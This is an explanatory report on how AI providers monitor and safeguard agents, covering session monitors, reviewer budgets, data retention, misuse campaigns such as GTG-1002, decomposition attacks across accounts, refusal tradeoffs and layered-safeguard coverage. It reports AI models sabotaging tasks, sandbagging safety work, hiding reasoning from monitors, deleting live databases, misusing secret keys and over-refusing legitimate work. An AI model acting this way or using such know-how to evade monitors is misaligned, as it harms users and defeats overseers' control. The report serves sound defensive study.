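
A monitor that acts during a session can prevent more of the harm when the harm happens slowly. If an agent is copying 6,000 customer records to a public website at 100 a minute, a monitor that reviews the session every five minutes can stop it after at most 500 records. A reviewer the next morning would find all 6,000 online. But if the agent deletes the whole database with one command, both the monitor and the reviewer would be too late to prevent it.

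Frequent reviews take a lot of computation because the record keeps growing. In a session of 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads everything after each action reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 action records. If it reviews the session after every 50 actions, it reads 10,500, and a single review at the end takes 1,000. A provider can reduce the computation by reusing work from earlier readings, but it still has to balance faster detection against the extra computation.

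OpenAI now monitors sessions on a large scale while they are running. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model can use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), automatic classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops.

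OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. These are the tasks people most want to leave an agent to do unattended, and if it stops at midnight, it may have made no further progress by morning.

### Cutting down the reading

No company has enough people to read every session. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024 when it launched computer use, which let Claude operate a screen by clicking and typing. A single click on a website might be part of a software test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern of activity shows which.

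*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A model first reduces each exchange with Claude, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. For example, 200 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each, 20 million tokens in total, might shrink to 60,000 tokens of summaries and then to a single report.

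The report cites typical exchanges and assigns the user's activity to a harm tier, which determines whether a person looks at it. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests abuse, she reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful uses that aren't on its list, and it flagged one such use, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. The worst real misuse Sumers and colleagues mention was a limited amount of advertising spam.

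This review took place after the event and led to warnings and bans. It suited spam, where a day's delay does little harm. As agents took on longer tasks with more access, providers still judged the pattern but began to act sooner, as OpenAI's 2026 monitors do.

A first check that uses little compute, like the one in auto mode, can reduce the reading further. Suppose a small model flags 2% of a million sessions and a larger model reads only those 20,000. If the small model catches 95% of harmful sessions and the larger one catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, the two together catch 85.5%, since the larger model never receives the sessions the small one misses.

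Randomly sampling unflagged sessions can reveal such misses. As with tests, a clean sample only sets an upper limit on how many harmful sessions remain. If 3,000 sessions sampled from a million all prove harmless, about 1,000 of the rest could still be harmful. Sampling therefore helps people measure how well a monitor works and notice new kinds of harm, but it directly stops very little harm.

### A reviewer's budget

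The number of people needed to review alerts is

sessions per day × share flagged × minutes per alert ÷ minutes one person can review per day.

OpenAI has published figures that can serve as a proxy for the share flagged. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it used its replay method to simulate 54,218 coding tasks by its own staff, with two models each redoing the last turn. A monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor found none.

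The monitor gave 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) a grade of 3. In one of the Astra turns, the user had asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Grades 1 and 2, which cover lesser problems such as exaggerating success, were far more common.

The table applies these rates to a hypothetical provider with a million sessions a day, assuming that each alert takes 15 minutes to review and that a reviewer can read attentively for six hours a day.

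| Alerts that people review | Alerts a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3, at GPT-6 Astra's rate | 630 | 158 | 26 |
| Grade 3, at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate | 1,350 | 338 | 56 |
| Grades 1 and 2, at GPT-6 Astra's rate (13.62%) | 136,200 | 34,050 | 5,675 |

A large company could afford 26 reviewers, or about 37 if each works five days out of seven, but not 5,675. Human review is possible only with ranking by severity, but this means that people see almost none of the problems the monitor grades as less severe, and it may have graded some of those too low.

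The true number could be much higher or lower. The simulation graded only one turn per task, so long sessions would raise more alerts. But the system that monitored OpenAI's own staff raised only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of real sessions. At that rate, assuming 20 million sessions, the invented provider would have 50 alerts a day and need about two reviewers. The two systems may define severity differently, though.

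A correct alert may be no use if it is ranked too low and waits in a queue until Monday. OpenAI's internal system pages the security team only for alerts with the highest priority. In one set of tests, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do an ordinary coding task while secretly sabotaging something. A specialised monitor that read the full session almost always detected the sabotage, but Astra had some success in keeping the production system from giving the sabotage the highest priority.

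### Long records

A longer session gives a monitor more evidence but also more chances to lose track of events. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when the model had written more reasoning, but long reasoning confused them in two cases. One point of confusion was whether the user had approved code before or after the agent ran it. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but this confusion matters because the order of events often determines whether an action was authorised.

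Summaries make long records manageable but can lose important details. Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. If a session needs 50 summaries and each has an independent 4% chance of being too inaccurate, the chance that at least one is too inaccurate is 87%. Most such errors would not change the verdict. But a monitor given three summaries that each record a payment to a supplier within the agent's limit cannot tell that the payments were parts of one bill.

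### Data that providers may not keep

A monitor can connect actions only if someone has kept a record of them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms use models under "zero data retention", where the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. Those checks would pass all three payments in the invented example if each payment were a separate interaction.

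Anthropic first responded by keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. This policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, took effect in June. The company's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the records, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags something. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

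Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and OpenAI used the difference to its advantage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August. The content either stays with the customer or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI's developer documentation now includes the system.

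Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under it, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, automatic systems analyse a moving window of them, and alerts go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic plans to make this broadly available later in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic is temporarily accepting the gap in detection that its 30-day rule was meant to close.

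The customer's staff may be better than the provider's at reviewing overeager actions, because they know who owns a database and whether the agent had permission to delete it. But a small firm may have nobody with time to read alerts, and the alerts will achieve nothing if the person misusing the agent is also the one who handles them. The provider can count alerts, but unless customers share the content, it cannot check whether the alerts were right or study the sessions that its monitor missed. The signals that Anthropic lists are mostly signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks, so it is unclear how well the system would detect an agent that deletes the wrong thing while trying to do its task.

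### Reasoning as a weakening signal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can sometimes identify the purpose of a step before its result is visible. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model got around the scanner, it wrote that it was doing so.

This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what it writes. In one test, models had to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer.

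Most of the decline in ordinary use occurred because Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down, so it writes less and sometimes almost nothing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a harmful task that requires a lot of reasoning should still leave evidence. A harmful deletion may not, because it usually requires very little reasoning.

Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times. This could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that the precedent alarmed several safety researchers more than Astra itself did, since competitors may take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that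 the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

OpenAI's main reply is that it relies first on training the model to behave well and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It also argues that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to detect without seeing the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions judged Astra more accurately than Sol, though in one test this was because Astra hid its violations more clumsily.

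The first reply is meant to make the monitor less important, but it partly depends on that monitor. Astra received 53% fewer flags of grade 3 or above in the simulation, which is some evidence that it behaves better, but those flags came from a monitor that judged the model's reasoning. If Astra writes less that is incriminating, some of the improvement may only be a drop in detection. Other results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI also measured outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data in simulated office work. Without the instructions that normally tell the model when to ask for approval, 18.8% of Sol's runs had a bad outcome, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. Astra probably does behave better, but the flags alone cannot show by how much.

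The loss of readable reasoning matters most when an action has both an innocent and a sinister explanation. A monitor cannot tell from a failed safety test alone whether the model was unable to do the work or chose to do it badly. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra deliberately does badly on safety tasks it dislikes. OpenAI is looking for other sources of evidence, including the model's internal activity, and says it will not let monitoring weaken beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. If future models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

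## Users who direct agents to do harm

Most safeguards for agents are designed for users who want to prevent harm. Approval prompts and action filters therefore do little to stop someone who tells an agent to break into a company's network, because he approves every prompt and the agent's actions match his instructions. He can also turn off the sandbox on his own computer.

To prevent misuse, the provider needs rules that the user cannot override. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, check requests and answers with classifiers, look for patterns of misuse across sessions and accounts, close the accounts of users who cause harm, and reserve dangerous capabilities for people it has vetted.

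### Training the model to refuse

An early test, *AgentHarm* (2024), gave agents openly malicious tasks that took several steps with tools. Many models complied with a large number of them without any trickery. It also tried simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. A jailbreak might make an agent comply but leave it unable to finish the work, so *AgentHarm* scored competence as well as compliance. The jailbroken agents could still do coherent, malicious work over several steps.

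Models soon differed widely in how often they refused. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful tasks. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), rarely refused, even when the request contained offensive language.

Newer models refuse far more often. *Claude Code*, an online transcription of test results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers malicious, harmless and "dual-use" tasks (those that can serve either attack or defence) in Claude Code.

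| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Harmless and dual-use tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |

Sonnet 4.6 received an extra reminder during the test and Mythos Preview did not, so the comparison is not exact.

New models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious agent tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation, which an attacker can make in one sentence, somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

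A refusal also leaves the user free to ask for something else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to stories that cited anonymous sources.

### Classifiers and bans

A provider can run classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden content and can block a task regardless of who wants it done. Providers also use probes, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs.

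Anthropic updated both after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found the accounts through automatic safeguards and its own investigations. The most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated agents rather than for their technical skill, so a classifier that looks for expert questions could miss them.

The 832 bans, a little over two a day, don't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Providers learn of some cases only because other people notice them. For example, Anthropic began investigating the propagandist after a tip from an outside research group.

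### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

The attackers chose the targets. Their software divided the work into small technical tasks for several Claude Code agents, which mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attacks, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also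 decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take, so the human approval at every important step came from the attackers themselves.

Claude complied partly because the attackers said they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Each task also looked legitimate by itself, and the agents had no information about the larger purpose.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, began prototyping an early warning system for autonomous attacks, and started developing better ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions.

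Detection across sessions caught the attack after refusal had failed to prevent it, but a handful of the intrusions had already worked. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check its results. Anthropic based its estimate of 80–90% on the volume and speed of requests, and could observe only what the group did with Claude.

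### A lone attacker with stolen keys

According to Anthropic, one French-speaking activist used Claude in spring 2026 to target 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. He broke into at least 14 of them. From one supplier he took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. He combined stolen data like this with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks to build a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the political movement he opposed.

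GTG-1002, a well-funded team, broke into a handful of its targets. The activist broke into a third of his targets, though they were probably easier to breach. Anthropic publishes the most notable cases it finds, so both are unusual.

For a month, one user ran his campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so he had no account of his own for a provider to close. His program switched between keys, which mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. A provider that cancels a stolen key also cuts off an innocent customer, and the thief switches to another key. The customer may be better placed to notice the theft, because its staff know which work they didn't order.

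Criminals search public code, phone apps and websites for exposed access keys and sell them through brokers. In one case, attackers used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Anthropic advises customers to guard these keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems.

### Harm divided among accounts

A user can also hide a harmful purpose by dividing a task into requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do, and only the combination of requests suggests fraud. If the requests come from several accounts, a monitor that checks each account separately will not detect the combination.

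Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack of this kind for security exercises. A weaker open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, and each agent knew only its own small task. On a set of difficult exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7–40.0% with the agents' help. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

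The researchers then built a monitor that remembers requests from all accounts. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It uses these numbers to group the request with similar ones from other accounts.
4. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to block the new one.

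The last step takes the most time, but about 99% of requests never reach it, so most users notice no delay.

In the main test, the researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
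| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor with memory also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Six people with full knowledge of how it worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, and the researchers used the weaknesses they found to improve it. The testers also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt in different accounts.

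These results are much weaker at the scale of a large provider. If 1.47% of harmless conversations led to a block, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. Real attacks are also likely to be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the advantage of memory shrank as harmless traffic grew.

### A limit on what memory can do

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different, ordinary piece of code. They may belong to three innocent strangers or to one attacker who will combine the pieces on his own computer. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, any rule that stops the attacker would also block the strangers.

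Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analysed an ideal detector that has the full history of requests and knows exactly what each one provides. Its success depends on whether honest users who ask for the same things as the attacker keep returning through accounts the provider recognises. If they do, an unfamiliar account stands out, and in the researchers' data the detector could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of those users' requests. If the honest users also came through unfamiliar accounts, it had to block 17.5% to stop every attack.

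Both figures assume that the attacker tries only once. Even under the better conditions, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen, because attackers learn from each refusal what to avoid. The provider learns much less, since it can't tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or blocked a legitimate customer.

Existing detectors did worse than the ideal one. The researchers tested them on 91 tasks and allowed them to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The best detector within those limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A version with perfect knowledge of each request and one memory shared across all users stopped every attack but blocked 22% of honest requests for the same pieces.

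One of the detectors that failed was adapted from the design by Brown and colleagues. The two studies' findings are compatible because they make different assumptions about honest users. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web conversations, so the pieces of an attack tended to resemble one another more than they resembled anything else. Sun and colleagues included 11,393 honest requests for exactly the same pieces, which made the attacker's requests harder to pick out. When they included far fewer, one detector within the limits cut the attacker's success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% within five attempts.

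Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to real use, and the answer probably varies by task. Many people ask for help reading a settings file, so an attacker's request for the same help is hard to pick out. A request about the controls of a particular power station stands out more because few people make one.

According to Sun and colleagues, to do better, a provider needs evidence from outside the requests. It could link accounts to real people, make new accounts expensive, or control what users do with the answers. An attacker whose task needs twenty accounts can open them in an afternoon if they are free. Verified identities are much harder to get in that number, but requiring them would also end anonymous use for everyone else.

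### The cost to legitimate users

Stricter rules against misuse also block legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests that it should accept.

The rates for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 show roughly how large the tradeoff is. Suppose users give agents a million security tasks a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. At these rates, Sonnet 4.6 would accept 191 of the malicious tasks and fail to complete about 25,000 of the legitimate ones, while Mythos Preview would accept 33 and fail to complete about 72,000. For each additional malicious task it refused, Mythos Preview would fail to complete about 300 more legitimate ones. Some of those failures may have nothing to do with refusal, so the number caused by refusals could be lower. A refused attacker can also try again,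 which reduces the benefit of refusing.

Security testing is the hardest case because a hired tester's request can look just like an intruder's. If the model refuses both, the intruder may find another tool, while the weaknesses in the client's systems remain. Anthropic argues that the abilities GTG-1002 exploited are also crucial for defence, and its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from that campaign. But a model that accepts both requests is relying on the user's claim to be a hired tester, and the attackers in that campaign also claimed to be testers.

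### Access tiers

Providers can avoid part of this dilemma by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, released with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has classifiers that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has some of those blocks removed, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. At the September release, Anthropic had opened a vetted-access programme for the life sciences and expected to relax the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users soon.

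Fable 5.1's classifiers are designed to err on the side of blocking. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Everyone may use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, which programmers need to do to fix their own code.

Anthropic also offers all its Enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's full skill but cannot direct it at someone else's network. This is close to the control over answers that Sun and colleagues recommend.

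OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access over time.

A tester who has passed the checks no longer has to persuade the model each time. But vetting takes time, and an independent researcher may find it harder to prove her good intentions than a large security company would. Vetted accounts also attract thieves. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI company's test system, took its keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

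Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models among the cases in its September report, and it credits the models' safeguards for this. That is encouraging, but the models were available for only part of the reporting period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### Agents on open-weight models

None of these measures apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computers, because no provider can read his sessions or close his account. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people with the model's files can retrain it to comply. Software for directing such agents in attacks is also publicly available, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used it or something derived from it.

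The agent still has to act on something, such as a bank, an email service or a company's network. Some people therefore expect these services to provide the main protection. A service can refuse a suspicious login whichever model is behind it, and may have information that the model's provider lacks, such as whether the network's owner has agreed to a scan. Existing defences also remain relevant, because Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and fake emails, and exploited software that hadn't been updated.

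The attackers are much faster than before. Some went from first access to large-scale theft within two or three hours. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Identity checks are not a reliable barrier either. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model also had programs that opened accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces and passed their automatic identity checks.

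A service also sees only its own part of a campaign. Anthropic could connect GTG-1002's attacks on about 30 organisations, while each organisation could see only the attack on itself. Social media companies usually discover an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas a model's provider may notice it while the operators are still writing them. When a provider improves a classifier, it protects every potential victim at once, but thousands of organisations, including political parties and charities with hardly any security staff, have to improve their defences one by one.

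Open-weight models have not yet made providers' safeguards irrelevant. Criminals go to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude although they could run open-weight models without permission, which suggests that hosted models are still more useful to them. The experiment by Brown and colleagues also suggests this, since gpt-oss-120b could not solve any of the difficult exercises until it had help from GPT-5.2. Until an open-weight model can do the whole job, attackers who need such help still have to send some of their work through a provider, where a monitor might catch it.

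## How the safeguards work in combination

Every safeguard for agents misses some harmful actions, so providers combine several, hoping that one will stop what another misses. Anthropic advises developers to limit what an agent can reach before trying to steer the model, so that a fixed boundary remains if every model-based check fails. An additional safeguard adds less if it misses the same actions as the others, and combining safeguards doesn't help if none of them checks the action.

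### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose a harmful action has to get past k safeguards with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on, and each safeguard's misses are unrelated to the others'. The share of harmful actions that gets past all of them is then

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

Three safeguards that each miss 20% of harmful actions would together miss 0.8%, provided their misses are independent. If agents attempted 200 harmful actions a day, one such safeguard would let through 40, and all three together would let through fewer than two.

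False blocks, however, add up when any one of the three safeguards can stop an action. If each wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, together they stop about 3%. A provider can avoid this by blocking only when two checks agree, as auto mode does with its quick check and second look, but then a harmful action gets through if either check misses it.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers provides a test of the rule because a person and the filter both judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the filter blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the filter allowed.

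| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The filter missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. According to the product rule, about 100 commands (9.5%) should have got past both, but 110 (10.4%) did.

The prediction was close only because the testers caught so few commands. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only six of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If their judgments had been unrelated to the filter's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The commands that the filter allowed probably also looked more ordinary to the testers.

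Auto mode doesn't ask the user about actions that the filter allows. The study suggests that asking would catch only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the user would have to answer every prompt. A more careful reviewer would catch more. With the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tried, people missed 24.2% of unsafe requests. Multiplying this by the filter's 11.0% miss rate gives a combined miss rate of 2.7%, but the true figure would be higher if careful people also tend to miss what the filter misses.

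### Shared blind spots

A simple model shows how much shared blind spots matter. Let s be the share of harmful actions that none of the safeguards can recognise, and r each safeguard's miss rate on the rest. If the misses on the rest are independent, k safeguards together miss

s + (1 − s)r^k.

The table assumes that each safeguard misses 10% of harmful actions. In the last column, half of those misses are actions that no safeguard can recognise, so s is 5% and r is about 5.3%.

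| Number of safeguards | Combined miss rate, independent misses | Combined miss rate, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Because the safeguards share a blind spot, the third adds almost nothing, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't help either. To get the failure rate below 5%, the provider needs a safeguard that relies on different information.

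The model's training, approval prompts and action filters all depend in some way on what the user wants, and the phishing exercise at Anthropic exposed this shared weakness. A network limit doesn't depend on what the user wants, but it has other weaknesses. For example, it didn't stop Claude Cowork from uploading data to an attacker's account at a permitted address. Anthropic lists both cases among those it learned the most from.

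Backups can also fail together with the thing they protect, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Harm in real sessions

These calculations leave out many of the user's protections, such as the model's own caution and any permission rules the user has written. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions includes the effect of all of them. It covered Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session.

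The researchers looked for unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. They found it in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level they tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because people leave auto mode running for longer. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. If it instead flagged a larger share of manual sessions, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks. The safety system may also flag sessions for attempts that the filter then blocked, which would increase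 the number of flagged auto mode sessions without adding any harm.

Users chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. Some people keep manual approval because they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, how often its grading model was wrong, or whether it compared similar tasks. The comparison is some evidence that handing approval to a filter doesn't lead to much more serious harm, but it cannot show that auto mode cuts the risk by more than half.

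### Coverage

A safeguard can't stop an action that it never checks. Coverage is the share of actions that a safeguard checks at all. If c is its coverage of harmful actions and m is its miss rate on the ones it checks, its overall miss rate is

1 − c(1 − m).

In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 91 of the 142 unauthorised changes reached auto mode's filter, so c, the share that reached it, was 64%. The filter blocked 30% of those, or 19% of the total, which left an overall miss rate of 81%. Even a perfect filter in the same position would have missed the 36% that never reached it, and adding more perfect filters there would not have lowered that figure.

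*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) presents a way to measure coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including ordinary tool requests, work that continues in the background after a command has finished, and jobs that the agent hands to another program to run later. It compares eight designs, ranging from no check to a check in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls every program's access to files and the network.

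The researchers first used each check's position to work out which paths it could cover. They then ran a fixed set of 15 actions on real agent software, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. No language model took part, so every run contained the same actions. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through the safeguard, "prevented" if something else blocked it, and "bypassed" if it took effect without a check. Before each run, the safeguard had to refuse a forbidden action, so that a safeguard that had failed to start would not be mistaken for one with poor coverage.

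The table shows the expected coverage for four of the designs. It leaves out paths that a design covers only in some set-ups.

| Position of the check | Paths covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for online tools | 1 | The full request |
| A gateway for all separate tools | 3 | The full request |
| The program that runs the agent | 5 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
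| The kernel | 13 | File names and network addresses, but not which tool or session they belong to |

Five of the 15 paths escape every check outside the kernel, so combining those checks still leaves those five paths uncovered. For example, adding a gateway to the check inside the agent's program gave more detail about some actions but covered no additional paths.

The runs showed the same pattern. The gateway and the internal check together covered all seven tool requests but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and using the network directly. ActPlane, a product that works in the kernel, covered seven of those eight but none of the tool requests. On these counts, using all three would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks at different levels.

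The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the expected coverage is based only on analysis. A safeguard may also wrongly allow or block an action that counts as "checked". For example, a check in the kernel may record that a program opened a file but be unable to determine whether the user wanted this. A filter's low coverage is less dangerous if a sandbox limits the damage, as it does in Codex.

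### Which safeguards failed in real incidents

Incidents can reveal gaps that nobody thought to test. In the table, "absent" includes safeguards that someone switched off on purpose.

| Incident | Setting | Safeguards absent | Safeguards that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Customer's project | A barrier between the agent and live records | – |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Customer's project | A barrier between the agent and the live database | The backup, stored with the database |
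| Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Security tests | Isolation from the internet, by mistake | Defences of three outside organisations |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal run at OpenAI | The usual safeguards of public models, live monitoring | The portal's own defences |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security tests at OpenAI | Cyber classifiers, the usual standing instructions, Auto-review | Network limits, separation between agents, response to alerts |
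| AISI, July 2026 | Security tests | Cyber filters and isolation from the internet, by choice | None of the targets' defences, as far as AISI knows |

### Failures in customers' hands

The agents at Replit and PocketOS were able to change live data, and they destroyed it. Neither loss required an attacker or any special skill. If the agents could have reached only a test copy, both companies' live data would have survived, whatever the models did. A separate backup would have let PocketOS repair the damage.

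These precautions are old and well understood, but someone has to set them up in each workplace. If 1% of a million customers give an agent access to live data and keep no separate backup, a single bad command could cause the same loss for any of those 10,000 customers. Improving the model or its filter makes such a command less likely for all of them, but the provider cannot easily find out which customers have no backup.

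The table contains more failures in testing than in customers' projects, but this doesn't mean that testing is more dangerous. A company can search the records of its own tests. A customer's accident usually becomes public only if the customer notices it and decides to talk about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

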